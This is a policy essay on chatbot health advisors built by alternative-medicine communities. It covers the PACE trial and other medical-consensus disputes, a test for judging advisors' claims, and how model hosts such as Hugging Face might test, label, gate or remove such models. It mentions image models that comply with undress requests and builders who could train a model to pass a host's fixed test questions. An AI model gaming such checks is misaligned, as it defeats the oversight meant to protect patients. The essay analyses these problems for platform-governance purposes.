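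The advisor might also help with visits to the doctor. Many patients hide their use of alternative medicine because they expect a dismissive reply. A chatbot that did not criticize the remedy could help a patient list what she takes, rehearse her questions and ask about interactions with her medicines. An advisor that described oncologists as corrupt would be more likely to persuade her to keep quiet. Someone with ME/CFS might also get useful advice on explaining the illness to an employer.

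A chatbot's company may benefit people who are ill and alone at night, but it also carries a risk. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who developed psychosis during a period of chatbot use. One case can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot caused it.

No published study appears to have measured these benefits among users of a community advisor. The benefits would probably be small and spread over many people, while the worst harms would fall on a few. The average effect on users could therefore look good even if some of them died of curable cancers.

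### Why it is hard to blame one source

The vitamin A poisonings show how hard it can be to trace harm to one source of advice. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., by then US health secretary, promoted the vitamin in a Fox News interview, and influencers were recommending it too. IFLScience's *After RFK Jr and others claimed vitamin A treats measles* describes a study that found online searches for such remedies began rising on 26 February 2025, a week after the first of several media statements in their favour. Reports to poison centres rose in the same period. But the measles outbreak also gave parents a reason to look for remedies, and news coverage may have made them more likely to report an exposure. The chief medical officer in Lubbock told CNN that she didn't know exactly where her patients' families had heard the advice.

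Enoch can have caused at most a tiny part of the national decline in MMR coverage among kindergartners. Coverage had already fallen to 92.5% in 2024–25, before Adams launched Enoch in July 2025, and it fell by only another 0.1 points the following year. Most children who started kindergarten in 2025 were due for their first dose in about 2021. Enoch could still affect children who are due for a vaccine now.

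Other influences can hide an advisor's effect. Federal vaccine policy was changing while exemptions rose. In New Mexico, where an outbreak reached 99 cases in 2025, MMR vaccine uptake rose by 55%, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year’s outbreak* (2026). If an advisor had dissuaded a few parents there from vaccinating their children, the overall increase would have hidden the effect in the state's figures.

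Several sources of advice may also each be necessary for the same injury. A mother might hear on a podcast that a vaccine is dangerous, ask an AI advisor whether that is true and then be reassured by a friend who skipped it. If she would have vaccinated her child had any one of the three been missing, each caused her decision in the ordinary sense. If the child then catches the disease, adding up the harm from podcasts, AI advisors and friends would count that child three times.

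Hospital records seldom show where a patient got health advice. Investigators in Texas found that hospitals had not recorded the remedies families used at home on any standard form. Hospitals could ask on admission forms which remedies a family had tried and who or what had recommended them. This would take little effort and might identify the first case involving a community advisor.

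## When the medical consensus is disputed or wrong

A chatbot that told patients in England to refuse graded exercise for ME/CFS would have contradicted the national treatment guideline in 2020 but been consistent with it by the end of 2021.

Cases like this are the best argument against treating disagreement with the consensus as a sign of danger. A consensus depends on which studies were funded and what they measured. Patients may notice an effect that no trial recorded, and they have a strong motive to check work that experts have accepted. A platform that had enforced the old guideline on ME/CFS would have suppressed the criticism that helped overturn it.

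### ME/CFS and the theory behind graded exercise

People with ME/CFS have lasting exhaustion, unrefreshing sleep and trouble thinking. The most characteristic symptom is post-exertional malaise, a worsening that may begin a day or two after slight effort and last for weeks. The most severely ill patients cannot leave their beds.

The name myalgic encephalomyelitis came into use after a 1955 outbreak at London's Royal Free Hospital affected nearly 300 people, mostly staff. In 1970 two psychiatrists, Colin McEvedy and William Beard, reviewed the case notes without interviewing the patients and attributed the outbreak to mass hysteria. American investigators introduced the term "chronic fatigue syndrome" in 1988.

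Around then, several British psychiatrists proposed that an infection might start the illness but that inactivity, lost fitness and fear of symptoms kept it going. If so, patients could recover by gradually doing more. Graded exercise therapy raises activity in planned steps, and the form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) used for ME/CFS tries to change the beliefs that discourage activity. Many patients objected that exertion made them ill. In surveys by patient groups, half or more of those who had tried graded exercise typically said it had made them worse. Respondents chose to take part, so the surveys can't show how common this was.

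### The PACE trial and the patients' reanalysis

PACE, the largest trial of these treatments, cost about £5 million and enrolled 641 patients at British clinics. All of them could see a specialist doctor. Three of the four groups also had therapy. One had CBT, one had graded exercise, and one had "adaptive pacing", in which patients plan their activity to stay within their limits. After a year, patients rated their fatigue from 0 to 33 and their physical function from 0 to 100.

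The investigators published the main results in *The Lancet* in 2011. Compared with medical care alone, CBT lowered fatigue by 3.4 points and raised physical function by 7.1, while graded exercise lowered fatigue by 3.2 and raised function by 9.4. Pacing made no clear difference, and serious reactions to treatment were rare in every group. In 2013 the investigators reported that 22% of patients had recovered with either CBT or graded exercise, compared with 7% with medical care alone.

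Patients who read the papers closely found that the investigators had loosened their definition of recovery after the trial began. Participants needed a physical function score of 65 or lower to join. The original plan required a score of at least 85 for recovery, but the investigators lowered this to 60, so a patient could get slightly worse during the trial and still meet that part of the definition. The investigators thought 85 was too strict because many people without the illness score below it. They calculated 60 by subtracting one standard deviation (24) from the average for a general adult sample (84). But most healthy adults score close to 100, and the sample included elderly people whose low scores widened the spread.

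Alem Matthees, an Australian patient, asked Queen Mary University of London for the anonymised data in 2014. The university refused and spent nearly £250,000 on the legal case, but a tribunal ordered it to release the data in 2016. Matthees, the psychologist Carolyn Wilshire and others then applied the original definition of recovery. The investigators themselves published improvement rates under the original plan.

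| Outcome after one year | CBT | Graded exercise | Pacing | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, as published in 2011 | 59% | 61% | 42% | 45% |
| Improved, original definition | 20% | 21% | 9% | 10% |
| Recovered, as published in 2013 | 22% | 22% | 8% | 7% |
| Recovered, original definition | 7% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

The differences in recovery under the original definition could easily be due to chance. About twice as many patients still improved with CBT or graded exercise as with medical care alone, which the investigators took as confirmation of their findings. Wilshire's group replied that the differences in improvement were no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons.

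A larger problem is that patients knew which treatment they were having and rated themselves. Both therapies encouraged them to think differently about their symptoms, which could change their ratings without changing the illness. On a six-minute walking test, the graded-exercise group covered 379 metres, and the group that received medical care alone covered 348. Healthy adults usually manage more than 500. Neither therapy showed a clear benefit for fitness or employment. About two and a half years after patients joined the trial, the groups no longer differed, though some patients had received extra therapy by then.

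The reanalysis showed that recovery was rare, and much less common than the published rates had suggested. It did not show that graded exercise harmed people in the trial.

### The 2021 guideline and its critics

NICE, the body that writes treatment guidelines for England, had recommended both therapies in 2007. Its replacement guideline was due in August 2021, but NICE postponed it after objections from medical royal colleges and published it that October. NICE now told clinicians not to offer programmes with fixed increases in activity, and to offer CBT as support for living with the illness rather than as a cure. It rated the certainty of the trial evidence as low or very low, partly because patients had rated their own outcomes and partly because trials such as PACE had not required participants to have post-exertional malaise.

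Many clinicians still defend PACE. In 2023 about 50 doctors and researchers, including the PACE leader Peter White, published a critique of the guideline in the *Journal of Neurology, Neurosurgery & Psychiatry*. They argued that NICE had downgraded sound trials by adopting a new definition of the illness and given too much weight to patients' accounts. They also said that NICE had misrepresented the exercise therapy it rejected as "fixed", when therapists in the trials negotiated each increase with the patient. NICE defended its methods in the same journal. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, concluded in 2019 that exercise therapy probably reduces fatigue. It began a replacement review after complaints, but abandoned it in 2024.

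The critics' best point is that NICE is inconsistent, since it recommends that patients manage their energy, an approach close to pacing, with very little trial evidence that it works. Patients answer that PACE tested a different version of pacing from the one they use. In 2025 DecodeME, a genetic study that patients helped to run, found eight regions of the genome linked to the illness in more than 15,000 people. This makes a purely psychological explanation harder to defend, but it does not settle whether cautious exercise helps some patients.

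### AIDS and long Covid

AIDS activists also disputed official decisions, and they were right about some of them. In 1987 Michael Callen, an American with AIDS, asked the government scientist Anthony Fauci to recommend a cheap antibiotic for preventing a deadly pneumonia. Doctors already used it for other patients with weak immune systems. Fauci wanted trials in people with AIDS first, and federal guidelines did not appear until 1989. Activists later won seats on the committees that planned trials. They also made mistakes. Some imported dextran sulphate from Japan, and researchers then found that the body hardly absorbs it when taken by mouth.

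In South Africa, patients defended the medical consensus against their own government. President Thabo Mbeki's government listened to people who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and it delayed effective drugs. Harvard researchers estimated that more than 330,000 people died as a result between 2000 and 2005. The Treatment Action Campaign, many of whose members had HIV, took the government to court.

People with long Covid began to study their own illness within months of the first cases. The Patient-Led Research Collaborative surveyed 3,762 people in 56 countries and published the results in 2021. The survey catalogued 203 symptoms and found that relapses after physical or mental effort were common, which gave researchers a list of things to investigate. Respondents volunteered online and only 27% had a positive Covid test, so the survey couldn't show how many infected people become ill for months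 or whether the virus caused every symptom.

### Chronic Lyme disease and autism

People who call their illness chronic Lyme disease have a similar complaint about doctors, but trials have not supported their preferred treatment, long-term antibiotics. Lyme disease is a bacterial infection spread by ticks, and a few weeks of antibiotics usually cure it. A minority of patients remain tired and in pain. Some doctors believe that the bacteria survive, and prescribe antibiotics for months or years.

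Two American trials published in 2001 gave 129 patients who still had symptoms after treatment for Lyme disease either three months of antibiotics or a placebo, and found no difference in health between the groups. In a 2016 Dutch trial, 280 people had two weeks of intravenous antibiotics, and those who then took antibiotics for another 12 weeks did no better than those who took a placebo. A smaller trial did find less fatigue after a month of intravenous antibiotics, but many patients had guessed which treatment they were getting. Long intravenous treatment can cause fatal bloodstream infections.

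Campaigners won political support here too. Connecticut's attorney general investigated the Infectious Diseases Society of America over its Lyme guideline, and the society agreed to an outside review. In 2010 the reviewers upheld every recommendation. The symptoms are real in both illnesses, and in both a community forced experts to re-examine their advice. Re-examining PACE weakened the official position, but re-examining the Lyme trials did not.

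The claim that vaccines cause autism became prominent with a 1998 paper about 12 children, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. Researchers in Denmark later followed more than 650,000 children, about 6,500 of whom were diagnosed with autism. The Atlanta Voice reports that they found no significant difference in risk between children who had the MMR vaccine and those who did not, even among children with autistic siblings. The American Academy of Pediatrics counts 40 high-quality studies since 1998, from seven countries and with 5.6 million participants, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

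### When official bodies disagree

The CDC had told parents that studies found no connection between vaccines and autism, but in November 2025 it changed its web page on the subject. *CDC reverses its stance on vaccine autism link* (Choi and Weixel, 2025) reports that the agency now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a link for infant vaccines. The American Medical Association and state health officials rejected the change. A health department spokesman told Axios (2025) that the change reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science", but did not answer questions about who had been involved.

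No study can rule out an effect of every possible size. In the Danish study, the rate of autism among vaccinated children was 0.93 times the rate among unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. This is consistent with no effect, but an increase of more than about 2% fits the data poorly. The CDC makes a narrower argument, quoted in Fierce Biotech's *CDC updates website to say vaccines may cause autism without new evidence*, that no study has shown that the seven vaccines recommended in a baby's first year do not cause autism. The Danish result does not directly address this argument because MMR is not one of the seven. But another Danish study, published in 2025, followed 1.2 million children and found no rise in autism with greater exposure to aluminium, an ingredient of several infant vaccines.

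The CDC's page on vaccines and autism still carries the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" above text that disputes it. A footnote used to explain that the heading remained only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that the agency changed nothing else. Cassidy then agreed to back the nominee to lead the CDC. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the agency also kept a reference to a retracted 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine. An advisor that retrieves the page could give either of two opposite answers and cite the CDC for it.

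Official advice on the vaccine schedule is also in dispute. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) describes how Robert F. Kennedy Jr., as health secretary, replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring balanced advisory committees. He blocked 13 appointees and the CDC's January cut to the childhood schedule, and set aside the new committee's votes.

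The government appealed only the decision on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges doubted that Murphy had explained his authority to block the appointees. The order was still in force then, and the committee had not met since March. In a separate case, a federal judge in California allowed a group of states to challenge the cuts, and Law360's *Feds Say States Lack Standing To Sue Over HHS Vax Overhaul* reports that the administration has again asked for the case to be dismissed.

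On 10 August, President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and more time between doses, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. Seitz and Armour (2026) note in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had produced no evidence linking vaccines to autism.

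Murphy ruled on how Kennedy chose the committee, so neither the ruling nor a successful appeal would be evidence about whether a vaccine is safe. Anyone who judged health advisors by whether they agreed with the federal government would have had to reconsider the advisors' vaccine answers in January, March and August 2026, although the evidence on autism had not changed.

### A test for claims

A better test examines a particular claim together with the action it recommends, whichever community it comes from. It has four questions:

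1. **How strong is the evidence?** Good studies may support the claim, contradict it or be missing. The assessor should read the studies themselves, including any reanalysis, instead of relying on one agency's summary.
2. **How bad would the harm be if the claim were wrong, and could the person undo it?**
3. **Would the advice replace a treatment that works?**
4. **Who bears the risk?** An adult may accept a danger that a child or a stranger has not agreed to.

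Simple arithmetic connects the first two. Let p be the probability that the advice is right, B the benefit of following it if it is right, and H the harm of following it if it is wrong. Following it is worthwhile on average only if

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H ÷ (H + B)

If the possible harm is nine times the possible benefit, advice must be more than 90% likely to be right to be worth following, but if the harm is a quarter of the benefit, anything above 20% is enough. Weak evidence can therefore justify resting after a relapse but not refusing surgery. This calculation leaves out consent, so an assessor should demand more evidence when someone other than the person deciding bears the risk.

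Strong measures, such as removing an advisor or blocking an answer, are justified only if two conditions hold. Good evidence must contradict the advisor's claim or show that the remedy is toxic, and acting on the claim must risk severe or permanent harm. The case is stronger if acting on the claim would also replace an effective treatment or endanger other people. Where evidence is missing, the advisor should at least say so. The examples below apply these standards to four invented answers.

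| Advisor's answer | Evidence | Harm if wrong | Replaces effective treatment | Who bears the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To someone with ME/CFS: "Avoid fixed exercise plans and stay within your limits." | Weak and disputed | Some lost fitness, mostly reversible | Disputed | The patient | Leave it, but mention the dispute |
| To someone still ill after Lyme treatment: "Ask for six months of intravenous antibiotics." | Trials of shorter courses found little or no benefit | Possibly fatal infection | Usually not | Mostly the patient | Borderline, with a prominent correction at least |
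| To a woman with early breast cancer: "Treat it with diet and skip surgery." | Strongly against | Death from a curable cancer | Yes | The patient | Intervene |
| To a parent: "The CDC hasn't ruled out autism, so skip MMR." | Strongly against | Severe measles, sometimes fatal | Yes, a preventive one | The child and others | Intervene |

The Lyme answer is borderline because a doctor must prescribe the drugs and may refuse. The woman with cancer has the right to decline surgery, and the objection is to the false claim that a diet would work as well. The MMR answer cites a real government page but misapplies it, because the CDC's argument is about other vaccines.

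The test can also work when the consensus is wrong. In 2012, an assessor with only the published PACE results would probably have concluded that evidence contradicted advice to refuse graded exercise. The advice still would not have warranted strong measures, because by the trial's own figures, a patient who followed it gave up about 9 points on a 100-point scale and could start the therapy later.

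### Too strict or too lenient

Many patient advocates would say that the first question gives power back to the experts who misjudged ME/CFS. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads people to give a speaker too little credibility, and Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd have applied the idea to ill people. Patients' reports rank low in the usual hierarchy of evidence, and few patients can run a trial to support what they report. Matthees needed more than two years and a tribunal just to obtain data from an existing trial. Hurried moderators may also skip the four questions and block anything that resembles anti-medical writing.

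A test that requires severe harm protects much of what patients want to say, but not all of it. If patients noticed a serious danger in a treatment that trials had found safe and effective, advice to stop it could fail the test even if the patients were right. Assessors could reduce this risk by allowing an advisor to report the suspected danger, but objecting if it tells people to stop treatment without seeing a doctor.

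Critics on the other side would point out that regulators expect a drug company to prove its product safe and effective before selling it. The test lets an advisor recommend almost anything unstudied, provided it has no known serious danger. Clinicians who defend PACE would add that the ME/CFS answer discourages patients from trying one of the few treatments with any support from trials.

Their more troubling objection is that an advisor can do harm without saying anything false. It might mention a real side effect, then a drug company's fine, then a doctor who regrets prescribing the drug. Each answer would be accurate, but the patient might still stop treatment. The Facebook research on vaccines found this pattern on a large scale and estimated that unflagged sceptical stories did far more damage than flagged falsehoods.

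Assessors could judge the decision that a whole conversation encourages, as well as each answer in it. They would then have to hold long conversations with the advisor while playing an undecided patient, and two assessors might well disagree about which decision the advisor had encouraged.

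## What hosting platforms can detect and do

A hosting platform can read an uploader's description of a model, but it has to test the model to find out how it answers questions about measles. If the answers are dangerous, the platform can respond with measures ranging from a disclosure form to deletion. No one appears to have studied how well any of these measures works on health-advisor models. The best evidence comes from image models used to make fake nude pictures of real women.

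### What a host can see

Hugging Face keeps a structured record of every model. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on the site, the record includes the uploader's name, creation date, task, tags, likes and downloads. Where uploaders name their base models, the host can also trace a model back through several earlier models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of downloads to models that have gone through two or more rounds of changes.

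Uploaders choose what to write in the model card. The Consumer Wellness Center states its aims openly, which makes its model easy to spot, but many uploaders write much less. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, of which 14% had disclosed training data and 18% had any information about bias. A host can inspect the training data only if the uploader has stored it on the site or hands it over.

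A host can't see how a model is used after someone downloads it. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* says that the company, which makes software for running models on home computers, doesn't see prompts when people run models locally. Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the browser demonstrations it hosts, because the prompts and answers pass through its own machines.

User reports can fill some of the gaps. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a person who reports a model gives a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and a description, and the site then opens a public discussion. This process suits developers better than patients, because someone who got bad advice at BrightU.AI may not know that the model has a page on Hugging Face. The people most likely to read that page are the model's supporters.

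Hosts could also search model names and descriptions for suspicious words. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for models without safeguards, using 55 search terms and lists of models from 15 prolific uploaders, and found 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then read their descriptions and kept 12,360, so about three in ten were false leads. A search for health advisors would probably return a larger share of false leads, since "vaccine" and "natural" also appear on the pages of ordinary medical models. Similarly, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) used words such as "realistic" and "teen" to find more than 29,000 models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, but the words alone couldn't confirm what any one model was for.

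### Why a host cannot read the weights

A moderator can read a post about vaccines in a minute, but can't review a model file the same way, because it contains billions of numbers and no single number represents a claim about vaccines. Comparing the file with its base model would show roughly how much the builder had changed the weights, but not which answers had changed.

Hugging Face's partner Protect AI automatically scans models for malicious code, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator. A model that tells parents to refuse the measles vaccine contains no malicious code, so it would pass the scan.

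The host therefore has to test the model's behaviour. This is fairly simple for image models. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, gave nine highly ranked image-editing models on Hugging Face the same six-word request to undress the person in a picture, and seven complied. According to the project page for its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the group then built a prototype that runs such a test on Spaces automatically. To test a health advisor, somebody has to decide which claims to ask about and whether each answer supports them.

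### A test with twenty questions

Suppose a host asks every language model 20 neutral questions, such as whether diet can replace surgery for early breast cancer or whether drinking chlorine dioxide treats autism. The questions cover only claims that strong evidence contradicts and that could cause severe harm, the standard set out in the previous section, so questions about exercise for ME/CFS would not qualify. A second model marks each answer, and the host flags any model that supports the false claim in at least eight answers.

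If a model has a probability p of failing each question, and its failures are independent, the chance that the host flags it is

P(flag) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 8, …, 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, examined more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The other figures below are assumptions, although the 10% matches how often Jia and colleagues found general models supporting false claims when asked directly.

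| Kind of model | Number | Chance of failing each question | Chance of a flag | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 664,800 | 10% | 0.04% | 276 |
| Weak, with no slant | 35,000 | 30% | 22.8% | 7,970 |
| Community advisor | 200 | 60% | 97.9% | 196 |

The test catches nearly all of the advisors, but they make up only 2% of the 8,442 models it flags. Nearly all the false positives are weak models with little medical knowledge.

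Comparing each model with its base would help a great deal. The host could flag a model only if it fails at least six more questions than its base does on average. An ordinary base fails two, so the threshold for its derivatives stays at eight. A weak base fails six, which raises the threshold to 12, and only about 180 of the weak models would reach it. The host would then flag 652 models, 30% of them advisors. It could give all 652 a second set of questions before a person read any answers.

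Real models would cause more false alarms than the formula implies, because a model's failures are not independent. A model that is wrong about one vaccine is likely to be wrong about others, so a second set of questions would clear fewer of the wrongly flagged models. The comparison also requires knowing the base model, which uploaders don't have to name.

Testing 700,000 models would cost about $117,000 in computing, at five minutes per model on a processor that rents for $2 an hour. Writing fair questions and reviewing the flagged models would be harder. The 20 questions would also have to change regularly, because a builder who knew them could train a model to answer them correctly. The test would miss a nearly neutral model that was given its slant on a website, through a system prompt or retrieval. It would also miss an advisor that used a selection of true facts to talk patients out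 of treatment.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face faced its first big decision of this kind in the summer of 2022. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) gives the fullest account. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, notorious for racism. He named the model GPT-4chan and ran it as a chatbot on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times before he turned it off.

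Kilcher then put the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in the browser. A graduate student tested the browser version four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Several well-known researchers called the experiment unethical.

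Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the public discussion on the model's page. He called Kilcher's experiments "pretty bad and inappropriate" but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added more disclaimers about its problems and limitations and disabled the demonstration and one-click deployment. The company had no content policy that covered the case and no moderation department like those of large social networks.

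Staff kept discussing the model and eventually blocked all access to it. One explained that they could not find a licence or a gate that would ensure people used it only for research. The interim offer would have stopped curious visitors from trying the model in a browser, but anyone with a little technical skill could still have downloaded it and run another bot.

One user objected to the block, arguing that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale think this is half of the problem. A model also contains content, because it can reproduce passages from its training text (GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its own) or restate the ideas in new words. A host may ignore this content if it treats the model purely as a tool, but it will struggle to judge what people may do with the model if it considers only the content.

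Gorwa and Veale describe three grounds for acting against a model as a tool: what the developer intended, how people have misused the model, and what misuse its abilities make likely. A host can usually judge intention from the model card. Past misuse is harder to establish, since for a health advisor the proof might be in a hospital's records. The 20-question test would provide evidence of likely misuse.

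### What the rules cover

Hugging Face wrote most of its rules after GPT-4chan. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, let it remove anything that caused it concern. A policy from August 2022 set guidelines for comments but none for models, and in June 2023 the company replaced it with a single list of rules for all content. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face argued that models need more in-depth analysis than static content. The list in force in August 2023 barred the promotion of "pseudo-pharmaceuticals", which might have covered a chatbot recommending bleach as a treatment.

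The current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it as of its latest capture in October 2026. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes the rule on deception, and ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes the rule on harm. The table compares these rules with the closest ones in GitHub's *Misinformation and Disinformation*, Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) and Gorwa and Veale's account of Civitai.

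| Platform | Date of the rule | Nearest rule to medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 April 2025 | Bars "intentionally deceptive Content", such as disinformation, and "Content that harms individuals or groups" |
| GitHub | Undated | Bars "Inaccurate or scientifically unsupported medical claims that endanger public health or safety" |
| Ollama | March 2026 | Users may not "Transmit harmful, offensive, or illegal content" |
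| Civitai | 2023 | Covers sexual violence, child abuse imagery, hate and suggestive images of real people, rather than medical advice |

Hugging Face's ban on deception does not cover a builder who sincerely believes that vaccines cause autism. The clause on harm could apply, but it is so broad that uploaders can hardly tell what the company would remove. ConductAtlas also records a clause that lets Hugging Face moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops.

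GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code and sometimes models, is the only one of the four with a rule that mentions medical claims. When applying it, GitHub considers disclaimers and citations to credible sources, and accepts that it may be unable to dispute personal accounts. That would protect a patient who describes a bad reaction to a treatment. But the rule covers what users post, and it is unclear whether posting a model counts as posting everything the model might say. Ollama makes users responsible for checking answers before relying on them.

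Video platforms have more specific rules. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* bars content that creates a serious risk of egregious harm by contradicting local health authorities on particular conditions and substances. A model host that copied this policy would have to follow every change in official advice. A rule based on the strength of the evidence would avoid that, but the host would need people able to judge the evidence.

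### Disclosure and warning labels

The mildest measure would be to make uploaders describe a model's training data and intended use before they publish it. Hugging Face's policy already requires users, before upload, to reduce the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Compulsory fields would presumably raise disclosure of training data well above 14% and make it easier for the host to find models that need testing.

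Disclosure on a model card doesn't reach people who use BrightU.AI or a phone with Enoch installed, because they never see the card. A host would also find it hard to check what uploaders write. Civitai had this problem in 2023, when its moderators reviewed new images from models of real people only if the uploader had marked the model as representing a real person. Most legitimate uploaders could write the disclosure in a few minutes, but a builder who trained a model on patients' private messages might not be able to describe the source in detail without exposing the patients. A short summary of the training data would be a reasonable compromise.

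A warning label is a stronger measure because the host can apply it against the uploader's wishes. Hugging Face has a "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag, which ConductAtlas describes as a way to gate models unsuitable for a general audience. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found the tag on only 1,916 of 11,598 uncensored language models, or 16.5%. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each. The study didn't test whether the tag deterred anyone.

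A label on a web page also isn't included when somebody downloads the file. The wording "Disputed medical content" would stigmatise an advisor trained on the experiences of people with ME/CFS along with one that recommends bleach. A fair label would have to specify what the model gets wrong, for example "This model gives false information about the measles vaccine." Some followers of Mike Adams might still see that label as a reason to use the model.

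### Search, gates and demonstrations

A host can leave a model online but stop promoting it. Hugging Face's policy includes "Unranking the Content" among its penalties, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026). This would keep a health advisor off the site's lists of trending models and away from people who might otherwise find it by chance, though direct links would still work. Gorwa and Veale point out that hosts publish so little about these decisions that outsiders can't tell how often they make them.

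Unranking would probably have little effect on an advisor such as Enoch, which already has its own audience. People who shared deepfake models got around search by uploading files to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model" and building a separate website where users could look up what each file was. The main drawback for legitimate users is that researchers would have more trouble finding health advisors to study.

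A gate requires users to take a step such as logging in, accepting a licence or giving contact details before they can download a model. Hugging Face lets uploaders add one, and it worked with Meta to restrict the Llama 2 models to approved email addresses. But the uploader normally decides whom to admit, and the Consumer Wellness Center would have no reason to turn anyone away, so Hugging Face would have to run the gate itself. Hugging Face doesn't verify contact details, and Gorwa and Veale suggest that such gates may amount to "friction theatre".

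Access restrictions have a poor record. Meta at first gave only researchers access to its original LLaMA model, and users quickly put a copy on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. GitHub required a login for a popular face-swapping program in 2018 but seems to have dropped the requirement in 2019. Such restrictions would also defeat the purpose for patients who run an advisor at home to protect their privacy.

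Disabling hosted inference means that the host stops running the model for visitors, as Hugging Face proposed for GPT-4chan. This can limit access for people who cannot install a model themselves. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) created image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face that recorded requests but never produced a picture. The Spaces were not advertised as sexual, yet 73% of the 1,081 requests they received in a week were sexual. In a separate review of popular Spaces that produce images or video, the researchers found that 3% checked outputs and none checked inputs.

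The report led Senator Maggie Hassan to write to Hugging Face on 30 July 2026. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she notes that the company had reportedly called it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform, and asks whether it had tried. Based on the AI Forensics prototype, a host could instead test each Space from outside and switch off those that fail. With 1.5 million Spaces on the site, it would probably start with the most popular.

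Turning off a demonstration barely affects legitimate users, since they can still download the file, but all other copies keep working too. It would have changed nothing for the CWC model, because its page showed that no inference provider was running it.

### Licence enforcement

A licence sets conditions on how people may use a model, and a host can remove derivatives that break its terms. These conditions are becoming more common. The share of Hugging Face models under OpenRAIL, a family of licences that forbids certain harmful uses, rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% at the end of January 2023. More recently, *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences with acceptable-use rules were replacing unrestricted ones among downloaded models.

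Some licences cover medicine directly. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bars the "illegal or unlicensed practice of any vocation or profession", including medicine. If somebody fine-tuned one of Google's open health models into an advisor that told patients to refuse surgery, a host could cite that clause. The next section discusses whether a chatbot's advice legally counts as practising medicine.

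This kind of licence enforcement cannot be used against the CWC model, because its base model, Mistral NeMo, has an Apache 2 licence without such a condition. A developer who expected enforcement could choose the same base model.

Hugging Face has already enforced licences in a questionable way. In 2023 it removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Chinese leader Xi Jinping, on the grounds that the licence of an underlying program banned political activities. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of President Joe Biden were still on the site. Gorwa and Veale argue that hosts should recognise only an approved list of licences with terms they can realistically enforce. Without such a list, a patient group's model could be removed because of an obscure phrase that a programmer wrote for another purpose.

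### Removal

When a host removes a model, it usually removes the model's page too. The largest test of removal so far began in May 2025, when Civitai announced a ban on models designed to imitate real people. Such models made up about 15% of the 221,304 items that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed on the site. Payment processors had pressured the company, which suggests that commercial partners can influence a host more than its own rules do.

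404 Media reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of these models. Users had started to organise an archive before the ban. After the announcement they hurried to save more, because Civitai had allowed only "a short period of time" before deletion. They moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face and wrote software to upload them in batches. Hundreds of people were still searching for missing models when 404 Media published its report.

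On these figures, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may have moved to other sites or stayed on private computers, so the share that survived is probably higher. The ban reduced the public supply and made the remaining models much harder for newcomers to find. But it did little to stop determined users, and no one seems to have measured whether people made fewer fake images afterwards.

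Smaller removals had similar results. In 2019 GitHub took down copies of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude images from photographs of women, after its creator had withdrawn the original. Gorwa and Veale found several copies on GitHub in 2023. Hosts can also miss models that openly break their rules. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornography of female celebrities, with explicit file names.

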